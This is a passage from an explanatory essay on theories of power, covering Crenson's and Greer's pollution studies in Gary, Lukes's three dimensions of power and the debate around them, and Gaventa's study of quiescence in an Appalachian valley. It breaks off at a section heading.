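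Comparing two cities cannot settle much, though, because Gary differed from East Chicago both in having one dominant company and in having a strong party, and either might explain the delay. Crenson therefore turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. The pollution issue tended to make less headway where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept silent about dirty air. A strong party usually held the issue back too. Crenson argued that this was because party machines offer specific benefits to specific people, whereas clean air benefits everybody and its costs fall on a few companies that will resist.

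There was an exception where industry had a great reputation for power. There, a strong party improved the issue's chances because it wanted to gain some of industry's influence, and its leaders could presumably use the issue to bargain. This result conflicts with the expectation that the powerful always side with each other. It also makes the study more credible, since a theory that could fit any evidence would hardly have produced it.

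Crenson also found that cities tended to ignore dirty air where business and industrial development was a local concern, which fits Schattschneider's point that one conflict can push another aside. Pluralists studied issues one by one partly because they tended to assume that issues rise and fall independently. If issues affect one another, different people may win in different policy areas while the same things stay off a city's agenda year after year.

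### Was it power?

Dahl's objection to Hunter's reputational method has less force against Crenson's measure of power, which may look similar. Crenson claimed that industry's reputation for power itself kept the issue out, so he had to measure what people believed about industry, whether or not they were right. A more serious worry is that the cause may run the other way. Leaders in a city where nobody ever challenges the steel company may conclude that the company must be powerful. The silence would then have produced the reputation, and a correlation between cities cannot show which came first.

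Debnam admired the ingenuity of the survey but complained that it reduced the cities to "little more than statistical artifacts". He also thought that Crenson needed a precise boundary between political and nonpolitical matters, because nondecision-making could operate only at that boundary, and that nobody had drawn one. The first criticism is fair to the survey but less fair to the chapters on Gary, where Crenson described particular people trying and failing to get an answer from a particular company. The boundary seems to matter less than Debnam supposed, since we can tell that East Chicago had an ordinance in 1949 and Gary did not, even if we don't know exactly where politics begins.

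The hardest question is whether people would still want clean air if it meant losing jobs. Lukes thinks there is good reason to expect that people would rather not be poisoned, but he assumes that clean air would not mean unemployment, and in Gary it might have. Time reported that U.S. Steel shut a mill of ten 65-year-old furnaces there in the 1970s, claiming that it could not yet curb the fumes. The mill had put out 2,700 tons of grit a year. Closing it could have put 2,500 people out of work in a city where unemployment was already approaching 15 per cent.

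A steelworker who kept quiet about the smoke in 1955 may have foreseen something like this. Perhaps the worker made a sensible trade and nobody suppressed anything, or perhaps the worker complied for fear of a severe loss the company could inflict, which is close to how Bachrach and Baratz define power. The answer depends partly on whether U.S. Steel could have afforded cleaner furnaces. If it could, people kept quiet because of a danger the company was free to remove. If it couldn't, residents faced a real choice between clean air and wages, but for many years the city held no debate in which they could have made that choice knowing the facts.

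Reputation was probably not the only barrier. Hurley's history of Gary after the Second World War describes manufacturers and affluent white suburbanites exploiting divisions of race and class to secure their own interests, while poorer residents were often stuck in polluted neighbourhoods. People who could have complained together may have been too divided to do so, and a researcher who looked only for fear of the company would miss this.

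Institutions can produce the same pattern at a larger scale. In *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, Szymanski (2025) asks why New Jersey built a much stronger system of air pollution control after the Second World War than Ohio, which had been a pioneer in the field. Both states had a great deal of heavy industry and worried about keeping their economies competitive. Szymanski looks for the answer in the institutions each state had inherited and their effect on bureaucratic politics. Such a legacy would not count as covert control on Debnam's view unless somebody had intended it to hold the issue back, whereas on the view Bachrach and Baratz took in 1975, inherited institutions are where one should look for power. The comparison can show that the legacies mattered, but it cannot settle whether covert control requires intent.

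### The river in the same city

Another comparison is between two kinds of pollution from the same steelworks in Gary. Greer (1974) studied the city's water in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*. The Gary Works emptied more than 600 million gallons a day into the Grand Calumet River and Lake Michigan, including about a ton of cyanide. Not even sludge worms could live in the river. Yet nobody had made water pollution a public issue in local politics until Richard Hatcher ran for mayor in 1967. He promised an ordinance and a new local agency, but did nothing about either after he won.

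Greer lists several reasons for the inaction. Hatcher lacked a majority on the city council and did not at first control the Board of Health. His top aides gave water pollution a very low priority, and local environmentalists were busy with air pollution. City officials knew little about what was happening to the river. Finally, there was a tacit fear that pressure on U.S. Steel might cause it to leave. Only this last reason is a clear case of anticipated reactions to the company, and an investigator who wanted to blame U.S. Steel could easily have cited it alone.

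Some of the other reasons for inaction later became less convincing. Hatcher gained a council majority and still took no action. Ignorance became a weaker excuse in June 1971, when a new health commissioner, Herschel Bornstein, arrived at the steelworks with a search warrant and took samples from the river. The works superintendent called it a "raid". Neither the state nor the federal authorities responded to the results, and Hatcher did not increase Bornstein's powers. Bornstein resigned, partly because he felt that City Hall had not supported him.

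That seems to leave fear of U.S. Steel as the explanation. But the same administration was making serious efforts, with moderate success, to control air pollution from the same plant, and the company could have left Gary over air regulation as easily as over water regulation. Fear alone cannot explain why the city acted on one and not the other. Greer points to geography, because Gary drew its water through a tunnel that reached three miles into the lake, and the prevailing current carried the steelworks' waste north-west, where it reached Chicago's water system three or four days later. Gary's residents breathed the plant's smoke, but their water was relatively safe to drink.

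The residents of Gary may simply have cared less about the river than about the air, so the case for suppression looks weaker for the river. The people of Chicago had good reason to care about it, but they did not vote in Gary and could not pursue the issue through its council. They had to act elsewhere, and in January 1972 the attorney general of Illinois sued the steelworks. We therefore can't use indifference among people who can take part in a decision as evidence that those who are harmed but have no say are also indifferent.

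### Four things to look for

The dispute suggests that a researcher should look for four kinds of evidence before concluding that an issue was kept out.

1. **An existing grievance.** Some identifiable people wanted the thing, and the evidence comes from their own words or actions. This respects Polsby's rule against outsiders who choose the issue for them. Drafts, letters and private complaints all count, so the demand need not have been public.

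2. **An identifiable barrier.** The researcher can name the rule, threat, norm or expected reaction and show that it affected the people with the grievance. Showing that somebody disliked their demand is not enough. Nor is showing that somebody tried to stop it. The barrier may be unintentional, in which case there may be nobody to blame.

3. **A comparison case where the issue did arise.** Similar people with a similar grievance raised it where the barrier was weaker or absent. The comparison can be with another place or with another time in the same place, as in John Gaventa's history of an Appalachian valley.

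4. **Evidence against simple indifference.** People can have a grievance and still rank it below other things, or leave the effort to others as Olson described. The researcher needs some sign that they cared enough to act, such as a costly attempt, or action soon after the barrier weakened.

The table applies the test to cases that have come up so far.

| Case | Grievance | Barrier | Comparison | Against indifference |
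|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air in Gary before 1962 | Clear once activists complained, less so earlier | U.S. Steel's reputation, and perhaps fear for jobs | East Chicago acted in 1949 | Activists persisted, but other residents may have put jobs first |
| Water in Gary before 1967 | Little sign of one inside the city | Tacit fear of U.S. Steel is a candidate | Gary's later action on air | Weak for Gary, stronger for Chicago |
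| Schools in Springdale | The administrators had basic grievances | Rural values and a tradition of unanimity | A similar town that decided by majority would serve | Unclear how much they would have risked |
| Poverty in Baltimore before 1968 | Poor black residents had many | Appointments and task forces, with little proof of their effect | A similar city with different boards would serve | The riot of April 1968 |

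Gary's air pollution is the best-supported case, mainly because East Chicago provides a comparison. The Baltimore case has perhaps the strongest evidence that people had grievances, but some of the weakest that a particular task force silenced them. A researcher can report this difference without declaring the whole case proved or disproved.

A case that falls short of the test may still involve suppression, for the reason Lukes gave. Often it will lack a comparison. A single worldwide negotiation over the long-term future would have no equivalent of a neighbouring city to compare it with, so someone would have to compare different rounds or forums and preserve the evidence while the talks were still going on. The test also requires an existing grievance. If power can keep people from forming one, the test will miss the people it affects most.

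## Can power keep people from forming a grievance at all?

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes argued that power can prevent people from forming grievances at all, and he called this "the supreme and most insidious exercise of power". A person who has never thought of complaining may be under tighter control than one who is afraid to. Lukes agreed with Bachrach and Baratz that a study of open decisions misses the issues that people keep off the agenda, but he objected that they still looked for power only where somebody had a complaint.

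### Three views of the smoke in Gary

Lukes described three dimensions of power and three views of it, each covering one more dimension than the last. The first dimension is winning open decisions, which Dahl studied in New Haven. The second is keeping issues from being decided. The third is shaping people's wants so that no grievance forms. The table applies all three to air pollution in Gary.

| Dimension | Conflict | Evidence | Power |
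|---|---|---|---|
| First | Two sides openly disagree about a smoke ordinance | Proposals, vetoes and votes | Getting one's way on the ordinance |
| Second | Residents object to the smoke, if only in private | Their complaints, and whatever stopped these from reaching the council | Keeping the complaints off the agenda |
| Third | The smoke harms residents, whether or not they object | Signs of what they would want if they knew the facts and could choose freely | Leading residents to accept the smoke as a part of life |

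Lukes placed Crenson's study of Gary on the border between the second and third dimensions of power. Crenson wrote that local institutions and leaders may "exercise considerable control over what people choose to care about". This can happen without propaganda. If a city never debates its air pollution, the few residents who mind the smoke never get the chance to persuade the rest, so they remain a minority. But Crenson surveyed political leaders, so his survey provides little evidence of what other residents wanted or had stopped wanting.

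### A grievance that nobody feels

Bachrach and Baratz wrote in *Power and Poverty* that if there is no conflict, open or covert, we must presume that people agree, "in which case nondecision-making is impossible". If everyone seemed to accept the status quo, they thought, no researcher could determine whether the agreement was genuine, and the problem might be one for a philosopher. Lukes pointed out that they seemed unsure whether they meant that this kind of power cannot exist without conflict, or that it can but we would never know.

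Lukes also asked what counts as a grievance. It could be a demand that someone can state, a complaint directed at nobody in particular, or a vague unease. A tenant who says flats by the river are always damp may not mean it as a complaint. Lukes suggested that people may accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, because they think it natural and unchangeable, or because they believe God ordained it for their good. Treating all such acceptance as real agreement rules out manipulated agreement by definition.

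Bachrach and Baratz should have recognised from their own category of manipulation that there may be no conflict for a researcher to observe, since manipulated people comply without recognising the demand. Even Dahl's book on New Haven contains an example of the third dimension of power. Dahl wrote that the town's early nineteenth-century elite believed it had the right to govern, and that the populace believed this too.

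Lukes also objected that Bachrach and Baratz had come to treat every nondecision as a decision by somebody. He thought groups and institutions could sustain a bias without anyone choosing it. He found their Baltimore study thin for this reason. They described what the mayor and some business leaders did to deflect black residents' demands, but paid little attention to the inaction and the influence of institutions that had long kept those residents from trying to enter the city's politics.

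### Power as harm to someone's interests

People affect one another all the time, so a definition of power has to pick out the effects that matter. Under Lukes's 1974 definition, A exercises power over B by doing something that harms B's interests, whether or not B resists or even notices.

Lukes's definition gives a strange result in Dahl's example of the teacher who threatens to fail a student for not reading a book. The teacher has a great deal of power by Dahl's formula, but may have none by Lukes's definition if reading the book is good for the student. Lukes considered two answers to this difficulty. One is that the teacher has "short-term power", which ends when the student recognises that the book was worth reading. The other is that everyone has a real interest in running their own life, so controlling someone who objects always harms them. He found the second answer attractive but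 leaned towards the first, although he admitted that a tyrant could misuse it.

The definition also makes every claim about power depend on a view of what people's interests are. Putting it "extremely crudely", Lukes said that liberals take people's interests to be the policies they openly support. Reformists add the wants that a political system ignores or submerges. Radicals think the system may have produced people's wants, so they ask what people would want if they could choose. Two researchers could therefore agree about every event in Gary and still disagree about whether U.S. Steel had power over a resident who never minded the smoke. Lukes accepted this and called power an "essentially contested" concept, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for concepts whose proper use people will always dispute.

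### How could anyone know what people really want?

Real interests, in Lukes's sense, are what people would want if they were free of the power that shapes their wants. Polsby had attacked this kind of idea in 1963. He argued that if an analyst may decide what a class really wants, the analyst can accuse any members who disagree with that judgment of false consciousness, meaning that they are mistaken about their own interests. No evidence from the members could then count against the analyst's claim.

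As a safeguard, Lukes left it to B, rather than to the powerful, to determine B's real interests by choosing under conditions of "relative autonomy" and, in particular, independently of A's power. A claim about people's real interests is then a prediction about what they would choose if A had less power over them. The researcher has to state that prediction, find a time or place where A does have less power, and see what they choose there. If they go on choosing as before, that counts against the claim.

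One way to test this is to see how people react when control suddenly weakens. Lukes took this idea from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who wrote in a Fascist prison about why workers consent to capitalism. Gramsci noted that the Church suffered incalculable losses when the French Revolution broke its contact with the faithful. Lukes added the example of how Czechs reacted when the Communist state relaxed its control in 1968. The French case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the revolutionaries also campaigned against the Church. People who left it may have been responding to a new power.

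In ordinary times, a researcher can watch what people do when they get a chance to leave a subordinate position. In India, the anthropologist M. N. Srinivas found that low castes often took up the customs and rites of Brahmins, including vegetarianism, and could rise within a generation or two, although in theory this was forbidden. This casts some doubt on whether the caste system reflected genuine agreement on values that outsiders reject, but people who climb a hierarchy may still believe in it. Lukes gave more weight to the large numbers of Untouchables who had converted to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality and offered some hope of escape from caste.

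The conversions are good evidence that many Untouchables were not content. They are weaker evidence for the third dimension of power, because people who leave at the first opportunity may have wanted to leave all along. In that case, power blocked an existing grievance rather than preventing one from forming. To show prevention, we need signs that the desire to leave was absent earlier and appeared after the influence weakened.

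An example that Lukes added in 2005 comes closer. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose members quickly stopped seeing value in traditions of deference they had once thought good. This is a change in what the women valued, not only in what they were willing to say. But joining a group can itself change what people value, so we would also want to know how much the organisers influenced them.

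### Who chooses the conditions?

Lukes's critics raised that worry and several others. Alan Bradshaw, who published the first critique of the book in 1976, argued that Lukes had borrowed a Marxist idea without keeping the Marxism. Marxists thought they could say where a class's interests lay because they had a theory of class and history, and without that theory it was unclear what "real" interests were. Bradshaw also doubted the thought experiment. If we remove A's influence, parents, priests and neighbours still influence B. If we remove their influence too, we are imagining a person outside society, who might have no recognisable wants.

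Ted Benton took the point further in 1981, arguing that even if B decides, as Lukes had said, an outside observer still chooses the conditions under which B's decision counts. The observer would have to know that enough of A's power had gone and that no third party, C, had taken A's place. The observer would also have to justify making autonomy the condition that matters. And if B had grown up under entirely different institutions, B might not be the same person. Benton called the political side of this problem the paradox of emancipation. Oppressed people are supposed to free themselves, but if power has distorted what they want, it seems that someone else has to tell them what to want instead.

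In 1997, Colin Hay objected to the attitude behind the theory. He thought it treated the ordinary person as an "ideological dupe" and assumed that an academic in an ivory tower could see that person's real interests.

Lukes answered all three in the second edition of the book, in 2005. He conceded that anyone who claims that power has shaped people's beliefs must judge those beliefs from outside, but he denied that this is condescending. He now used "false consciousness" to mean the result of a power to mislead, through censorship, disinformation or presenting a custom as a fact of nature. Such power only ever works in part. For example, the philosopher Susan Bordo observed that women who diet or have cosmetic surgery often know exactly what their culture rewards, and are not fools to pursue it.

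This seems a good reply to Hay when the researcher can point to something false or hidden. Saying that a censor misled a newspaper's readers does not insult them. The reply is less convincing when people simply grew up with a norm. Lukes himself agreed with the philosopher Charles Taylor that we come to like the foods our families gave us as children, and that it would be silly to call this domination.

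Lukes conceded more in his answer to Bradshaw and Benton. He wrote that there is no single correct list of real interests, and that what counts as one depends on the researcher's purpose, framework and methods, which the researcher has to justify. His treatment of Gary shows how this might work. In 1974 he had assumed that clean air need not lead to job losses. In 2005 he suggested that if steelworkers have to trade one for the other, their real interest is in having both, which would require pollution controls throughout the United States so that no town lost out by acting alone. This deals with the steelworkers' dilemma better, but it also means that U.S. Steel was not the only body that could have resolved it.

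A drawback of this answer is that researchers with different frameworks may disagree about whether power was at work without either being mistaken. This is a bigger problem for value systems than for air pollution, because people with almost any outlook have reason to want healthy lungs, but they disagree about whether distant star systems should stay untouched. Lukes himself raised a similar case, that of Christian believers who refuse life-saving treatment because they think it violates God's will and would damn them. Their interest in staying alive conflicts with their view of what life is for, and Lukes offered no general rule for deciding which reflects their real interest.

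An analyst who claims that people would really want the stars left alone is imposing a view. It seems safer to ask how people came to want what they want, and whether anyone hid information from them, misled them or punished the alternatives. We can investigate those questions without first deciding which value system is right.

### What changed in 2005

In new chapters for the second edition, Lukes called his 1974 definition of power "entirely unsatisfactory". One mistake was to define power by its exercise, when it is a capacity that people may have without ever using it or needing to. Under an authoritarian government, for example, writers censor themselves, so the censor has less to do. A large delegation at the allocation talks could have this kind of power over a small one without ever having threatened it. Lukes also warned against confusing power with resources, since the United States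 had military superiority in Vietnam and still could not get its way.

The other main mistake was to treat all power over people as harmful. A teacher, an orchestra conductor and a law requiring seat belts all constrain people, often to their benefit. Lukes now treated domination as one kind of power among others. Borrowing from Spinoza, he described it as power that makes people less free to live by their own nature and judgment. In Dahl's example, then, the teacher does have power over the student, and the remaining question is whether the teacher dominates the student.

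Lukes also stopped writing as if each person had a single set of interests. People have preferences, which may be open or hidden. They also have welfare interests in things they generally need whatever they want from life, such as health, food and safety. Finally, they have an interest in living a worthwhile life, and they disagree deeply about what that involves. A value system belongs mostly to this last kind of interest.

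The new chapters also took up adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have scaled down to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster had illustrated them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Scaling down one's wants can be sensible, and Stoics and Buddhists do it deliberately, but Elster was concerned with people whose wants shrink without their choosing it.

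Lukes takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey asked widows and widowers about their health. Women were considerably worse off than men in health and nutrition, yet 48.5 per cent of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. For "indifferent" health alone, a vaguer category, the figures were 45.6 per cent and zero.

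Sen's example shows that we cannot measure how well people are doing by asking whether they are satisfied. It does not show why the widows answered as they did. They may have learned to expect so little that poor health seemed normal, or they may have known they were ill and seen no point in saying so to a stranger. James Scott, who thinks that subordinate people usually hide their dissent, would suspect that they knew. We also cannot learn from the survey who, if anyone, taught the widows to expect so little.

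Elster doubted that rulers could teach people resignation. He argued that some states of mind arise only as by-products of something else, and that trying to produce them is self-defeating, as when someone tries hard to make another person act spontaneously. Lukes replied that resignation is not obviously such a state, and that power can in any case shape what people want without anyone planning it. He agreed with Elster that researchers should not assume that the people who benefit from resignation caused it.

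In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), which Lukes quotes at length, John Stuart Mill argued that men wanted women to be willing slaves rather than forced ones, and used the whole of education to make them so. Girls learned from their earliest years that a good woman submits and lives for others. Wives also depended on their husbands for nearly everything, so they had a practical reason to be agreeable. The two causes are hard to separate, since a woman who submitted might have believed what she had been taught or might have been looking after herself. Mill added that more and more women were clearly aware of their situation, so the education had not fully worked.

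Some theorists go further than Lukes. The French philosopher Michel Foucault suggested in his earlier work that power makes people into the subjects they are. Lukes objected that if power had made us entirely, nobody could be more or less free of it, and resistance would be impossible to understand. He noted that Foucault later disowned such an extreme view. Haugaard (2020), in *The four dimensions of power*, adds a dimension of "ontology" to Lukes's three.

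The third edition of Lukes's book, published in 2021, adds two chapters, "Domination and Consent" and "Exploring the Third Dimension", which develop the theory and present empirical cases. A March 2026 edition adds an introduction on the current state of the debate. The book still includes the original 1974 text, so readers see the old definition before the correction.

### Does anyone have to be responsible?

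Lukes held, in 1974 and in his later work, that calling something power implies that people, alone or in groups, could have acted differently. If they could not have, the outcome is due to structure, meaning the rules, roles and circumstances within which people act. He thought one reason to identify who has power is to identify who is responsible.

People can be responsible for effects they never intended or knew about, as long as they could have found out. If a drug company sells a dangerous medicine without testing it properly, it exercises power over its customers even if its managers believe the medicine is safe. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power over smokers before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

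In *On power and responsibility*, the political scientist Clarissa Hayward (2006) argues that Lukes is wrong to separate power from structure, because doing so leaves out many serious and unequal limits on people's freedom. Her own standard is democratic, in that she considers a power relation more legitimate the more it allows the people it affects to help shape and reshape it.

In *Nobody to Shoot?* (2012), Hayward and Lukes debate the question using the example of American housing. From the 1930s the Federal Housing Administration, which insured home loans, favoured racially segregated neighbourhoods. Until the early 1960s it insured mortgages on nearly a third of the country's new housing, and less than two per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans. Both writers would call this power, because identifiable officials made and applied the policy. By 2008 no government agency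 discriminated in this way. Yet white families had built up wealth in their houses, and towns that raised and spent their own taxes had reason to keep poorer people out. Homeowners who were only protecting the value of their property helped to maintain segregation.

Hayward says that this is still power, although there may be nobody to blame. The essay takes its title from a scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is responsible for knocking down his house. The tractor driver tells him that the orders came from the bank, which gets its own orders from the East, and that "maybe there's nobody to shoot."

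Lukes worries that powerful people are too fond of this answer. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, senior Pentagon officials said the constitution had held them back from sending in troops. A sheriff in Michigan also faced formal rules, but he ignored his governor's plea to wait for an official request before sending food, water and a rescue team. His example suggests that some officials who said they had no choice did have one. Lukes also holds that people who can fix a problem they did not cause are, to that extent, powerful and responsible.

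This brings the two fairly close. Both accept that people can share political responsibility for changing an arrangement without being morally at fault for it. They still disagree, mainly about which cases to call "power", though each thinks the other's usage leads people to overlook something important. Bates (2010), in *Re-structuring Power*, finds both of their accounts of structure unsatisfactory and argues that each fails to explain some cases.

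Keith Dowding, a rational choice theorist of power, would classify many of these cases as "systematic luck", in which a group's position in society brings it what it wants even if it does nothing to get it. He also warns of a "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, other people must be stopping them. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, trace his approach to the political philosopher Brian Barry, who defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" as the amount by which trying increases that probability. An actor has more power if it remains decisive against a wider range of opposition.

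Suppose two delegations at the allocation talks both like the existing rules, and each has a 0.95 chance of keeping them without doing anything. So far both are very lucky, and we can't tell whether either is powerful. Now suppose most of the other delegations turn against the rules, so the chance of keeping them without a fight falls to 0.1. If one delegation could raise it to 0.8 by fighting, its decisiveness is 0.7, and it was powerful all along. If the other could raise it only to 0.15, it was mostly lucky.

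Lukes and Haglund object that talk of luck takes inequality out of politics. Business owners constrain governments simply by running their companies, since voters punish a government when investment falls. The owners' power also depends on laws and institutions, as the difference between Scandinavia and other capitalist countries shows. Dowding could fairly answer that he never meant pure chance, since he calls systematic luck "closer to fortune or destiny than to simple chance". But Lukes and Haglund are right that we should ask who maintains the lucky position. In *Agency and structure*, Dowding himself calls the divide between agents and structures false.

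### A default that nobody chose

In an earlier example, organisers deliberately kept a proposal for untouched star systems off the agenda by requiring every proposal to include a plan for using the resources it covered. Suppose instead that they copied the proposal form from an old agreement on sharing minerals, that the form had always asked for such a plan, and that nobody noticed what this would rule out. A delegation that wants the stars left alone reads the form, concludes that the talks are about something else, and submits nothing. After enough years of such forms, its members might come to think of a star system as something that somebody has to use, and no longer feel that anything is missing.

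On Lukes's account, if a few hours' checking would have revealed the problem, the organisers exercised power without knowing it, as the careless drug company did. They did not exercise power if nobody could have foreseen the problem, but once somebody points it out, they are answerable for keeping the form.

Hayward would ask whether the people the form affects have any way to change it, and she could answer that without settling what the organisers could have known. Dowding would say the delegations that want to use the stars have been lucky, and would ask whether they could defend the form if the others turned against it.

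The answer affects what an investigator looks for. Someone who assumes there must be a culprit will search for a memo or a threat, find neither, and may conclude that nobody excluded anything. An investigator who follows Hayward will examine the form. The remedy differs too, because replacing the organisers won't help if their successors use the same form. Haugaard and Pettit, in *A conversation on power and republicanism*, agree that many inequalities are unintended effects of this kind and that they still matter morally. They add that such structures are harder to contest when people think they are natural, and give private property as an example. If a form treats every star system as something to use, people could easily fail to see that as a choice.

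Blame still matters because it gives people a reason to check their forms in advance, especially if the talks could lead to lock-in, an arrangement that later generations cannot realistically undo. After lock-in, nobody could act otherwise, so on Lukes's account the exclusion would no longer be an exercise of power, although the people living under it would be no freer. Responsibility would lie with those who were at the talks while the form could still be changed.

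## What did Gaventa find in the Appalachian valley?

In 1971 John Gaventa, a new graduate, joined a student project on land ownership in the coal counties of Appalachia, a mountain region of the eastern United States. He learned that a British company was one of the biggest landowners. Residents of one valley knew he was about to study in Britain, and asked him to find out who owned their land and tell the owners how bad things were. He turned the search into a doctorate at Oxford, where he studied with Lukes, and then a book, *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), in which he looks for all three dimensions of power in the valley's history.

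Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, recalled that he had started by asking why he found quiet amid glaring inequality, "where one might intuitively expect upheaval", and what it would take for rebellion to begin. He called this quiet *quiescence*, meaning the absence of protest among people who have cause for it. The term applies whether those people are afraid, resigned or busy with other things.

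### One owner

The Clear Fork Valley lies on the border between Kentucky and Tennessee. In the early 1970s the American Association Ltd of London owned about 85 per cent of its land, some 50,000 acres. Gaventa gave these figures in *In Appalachia* (Southern Exposure, 1973), an angry article written during the research, and he has since put the share at 90 per cent. The company's chairman, Sir Denys Lowson, was a former Lord Mayor of London who controlled an estimated 88 companies. The American Association's listed value was half of one per cent of his estimated wealth.

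More than 2.2 million tons of coal left the company's land each year. The mining firms paid the company royalties of 20 cents to a dollar a ton, which would come to about $440,000 to $2.2 million a year. In the valley, 30 per cent of the workforce had no job, and over 70 per cent of the people who had stayed had incomes below $4,000 a year. The county's mining jobs had fallen from 1,230 in 1952 to 282 in 1958.

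The company also paid little tax. It owned 17 per cent of the land surface of Claiborne County, Tennessee, and perhaps 90 per cent of the county's coal reserves, but in 1970 it provided 3 per cent of local revenue. Assessors valued large areas of untouched coal at $25 an acre, less than the cheapest farmland. Schools and roads lacked money as a result. The county set the assessments, so people in the valley had a public body to complain to, unlike the city residents in Schattschneider's example.

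Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of study notes on the book's opening chapter, lists how Gaventa proposed to study protests that had not happened. He would collect evidence from people who took no part in politics as well as from those who did. He would trace how an apparent agreement had come about, and look for links between what powerful people said and what others came to believe. He would also watch what happened when control weakened or outside help arrived, and compare similar groups that faced different powers. If he found no mechanism, he would have to accept that the valley's people might really agree with the way things were. This partly answers Merelman's complaint that no observation could count against such a theory.

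Gaventa used newspapers, courthouse records and interviews for the history. The courthouse deeds alone would have misled him, because they show that the company had good title to the land.

### How the company got the land

Residents remembered it differently. In the late 1880s a Scottish-Canadian promoter, Alexander Arthur, set up the American Association with British money, and it acquired about 80,000 acres in this valley and others nearby. Some families sold for fifty cents or a dollar an acre because they did not know what the coal was worth. One mountain reportedly went for a hog rifle. According to other stories, the company's agents had men jailed and offered to post bail in return for their land, or burned out families that refused to sell. These are family memories from some eighty years later, and nobody can check most of them because many of the courthouse records have burned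 or disappeared.

British investors put about $20 million into the area between 1888 and 1892. The company built the town of Middlesborough in the next valley and had a controlling interest in the town's banks, industry and railways. *Harper's Magazine* described "the last of the mountaineers passing away before the breath of civilization". In 1891 townspeople held a three-hour mass meeting to thank the company's officers.

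Gaventa uses the boom mainly to illustrate the third dimension of power. Force and trickery decided who got the land, and dependence on one company discouraged complaints. But he argues that the promoters also taught people to see the new order as progress and the old mountain life as backward. They showed off the new order's luxuries, exaggerated its benefits and gave places new English names.

The evidence for this last step is rather thin. Magazine articles and speeches show what the promoters wanted people to believe. The crowd at the mass meeting came from a boom town full of new arrivals, so we can learn little from its gratitude about the families who had lost their land. A 1905 history of the coalfield described the company's 200 to 300 mountain tenants as "true friends" who helped to protect its property, but they had good reason to be friendly because they could lose their homes.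 In Gaventa's own interviews, however, residents whose homes belonged to the company would often point out a mountain from the porch and tell him, "They stole it from my daddy." Such families had never accepted that the company acquired the land fairly, although few of them said so in public.

The boom collapsed in the financial panic of 1893, and the company mortgaged its 80,000 acres for $1.5 million. In 1894 a federal court ordered an auction. A company with almost the same name and essentially the same shareholders bought the land back for $25,000, and the auctioneer soon became its general manager. Creditors sued for fraud, but nobody knows the result, because the records burned in one courthouse and disappeared from another.

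### The defeat of the miners, 1929 to 1933

Miners in the area did rebel once, at the start of the Great Depression. After coal companies cut wages, many miners in Bell County, Kentucky, and neighbouring Harlan County tried in 1931 to join the United Mine Workers, the main union in the coalfields. The companies dismissed them and evicted them from company houses. When the United Mine Workers pulled back, some miners turned to the Communist-led National Miners Union, which called a strike for January 1932. Deputies and company guards broke up meetings and arrested organisers, and in February one of them shot and killed Harry Simms, a young organiser. The strike collapsed soon afterwards.

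In the first dimension of power, the miners lost an open fight. The evictions and the shooting also belong to the second, because they were a warning to anyone thinking of making the same demands. Gaventa saw the third dimension in the way a dispute about pay turned into one about religion and patriotism. Local newspapers and preachers attacked the union as foreign and godless, and some of its own local leaders denounced it after they learned what Communists thought of religion.

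The denunciations show that this argument mattered to some miners, but not that anyone had manipulated them, since a devout miner could reject an atheist organisation for reasons of his own. The union's sympathisers may also have helped to change the subject. Theodore Dreiser and other well-known writers came to investigate, and much of the national argument that followed was about free speech. This looks like an example of Schattschneider's point that a bigger conflict can draw attention away from a smaller one.

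Later events support part of Gaventa's theory and challenge another part. From 1933, federal law gave some protection to union organising, and the United Mine Workers then became a strong force in the region. The miners had evidently still wanted a union but kept quiet because organising was dangerous.

### What candidates left out

Gaventa's chapter on local elections deals with the second dimension. Land ownership and the company's tax bill were obvious subjects for a county campaign, but candidates rarely raised them. He attributed this to residents' vulnerability. A family might depend on the company for its house, on a coal operator for wages, and on local politicians for a public job or a repaired road, and could lose any of these by offending whoever provided it.

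The life of Lewis Lowe, a miner for 46 years, shows how easily the company could evict a tenant. One winter it told him that he, his wife and their six children had three days to leave because strip miners were coming to bulldoze the land. He had to leave company land twice before he saved enough, in 1960, to buy half an acre, which mud from a strip mine later ruined. Lowe doesn't seem to have been evicted for complaining, so his case isn't evidence that the company punished critics. But any tenant who thought of complaining would have known that the company could remove them whenever it liked.

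During the 1972 presidential election, Gaventa heard very few residents of the valley discuss the candidates or the issues, and saw no rallies or campaign literature. Some citizens did organise around that time to demand that officials enforce the tax law, but the assessments stayed much the same. So at least some people cared about the issue, and those who had stayed out of it were probably right to expect little from the county. This weakens the case for inferring, as a pluralist might, that quiet residents were satisfied.

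### A union that silenced its members

Gaventa found that leaders of the miners' union, which might have spoken for the valley's people, also kept members quiet. In 1969 a reformer, Jock Yablonski, ran against the union's national president, Tony Boyle, and lost. Three weeks later gunmen murdered Yablonski, his wife and his daughter. Officials of District 19, the union branch that covered the valley, had helped to arrange the killings, and a jury later convicted Boyle of ordering them. Reformers won a court-ordered new election in 1972, but most voters in District 19 still backed Boyle.

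Gaventa wanted to know why miners would support a leader like Boyle. Part of his answer belongs to the second dimension, since members depended on the union for pensions and medical care, and its officers could make life difficult for a dissenter. The rest belongs to the third dimension, since loyalty to the union built by earlier leaders passed to whoever ran it. Many homes Gaventa visited had a picture of John L. Lewis, the union's most famous president, and criticism of Boyle could feel like an attack on Lewis's union itself.

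Federal officials supervised the 1972 vote, which makes fear a weaker explanation for members' support of the union's leaders. Dependence and loyalty remain as explanations, but not all of the loyalty came from manipulation. The union had won its members higher wages and medical care, so they had reason to be grateful. Calling their support an effect of power would require showing that the leaders had hidden something from them or taught them to distrust reformers. The leaders did try to hide the murder, but it had become public knowledge well before the second vote.

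### Half an acre for a clinic

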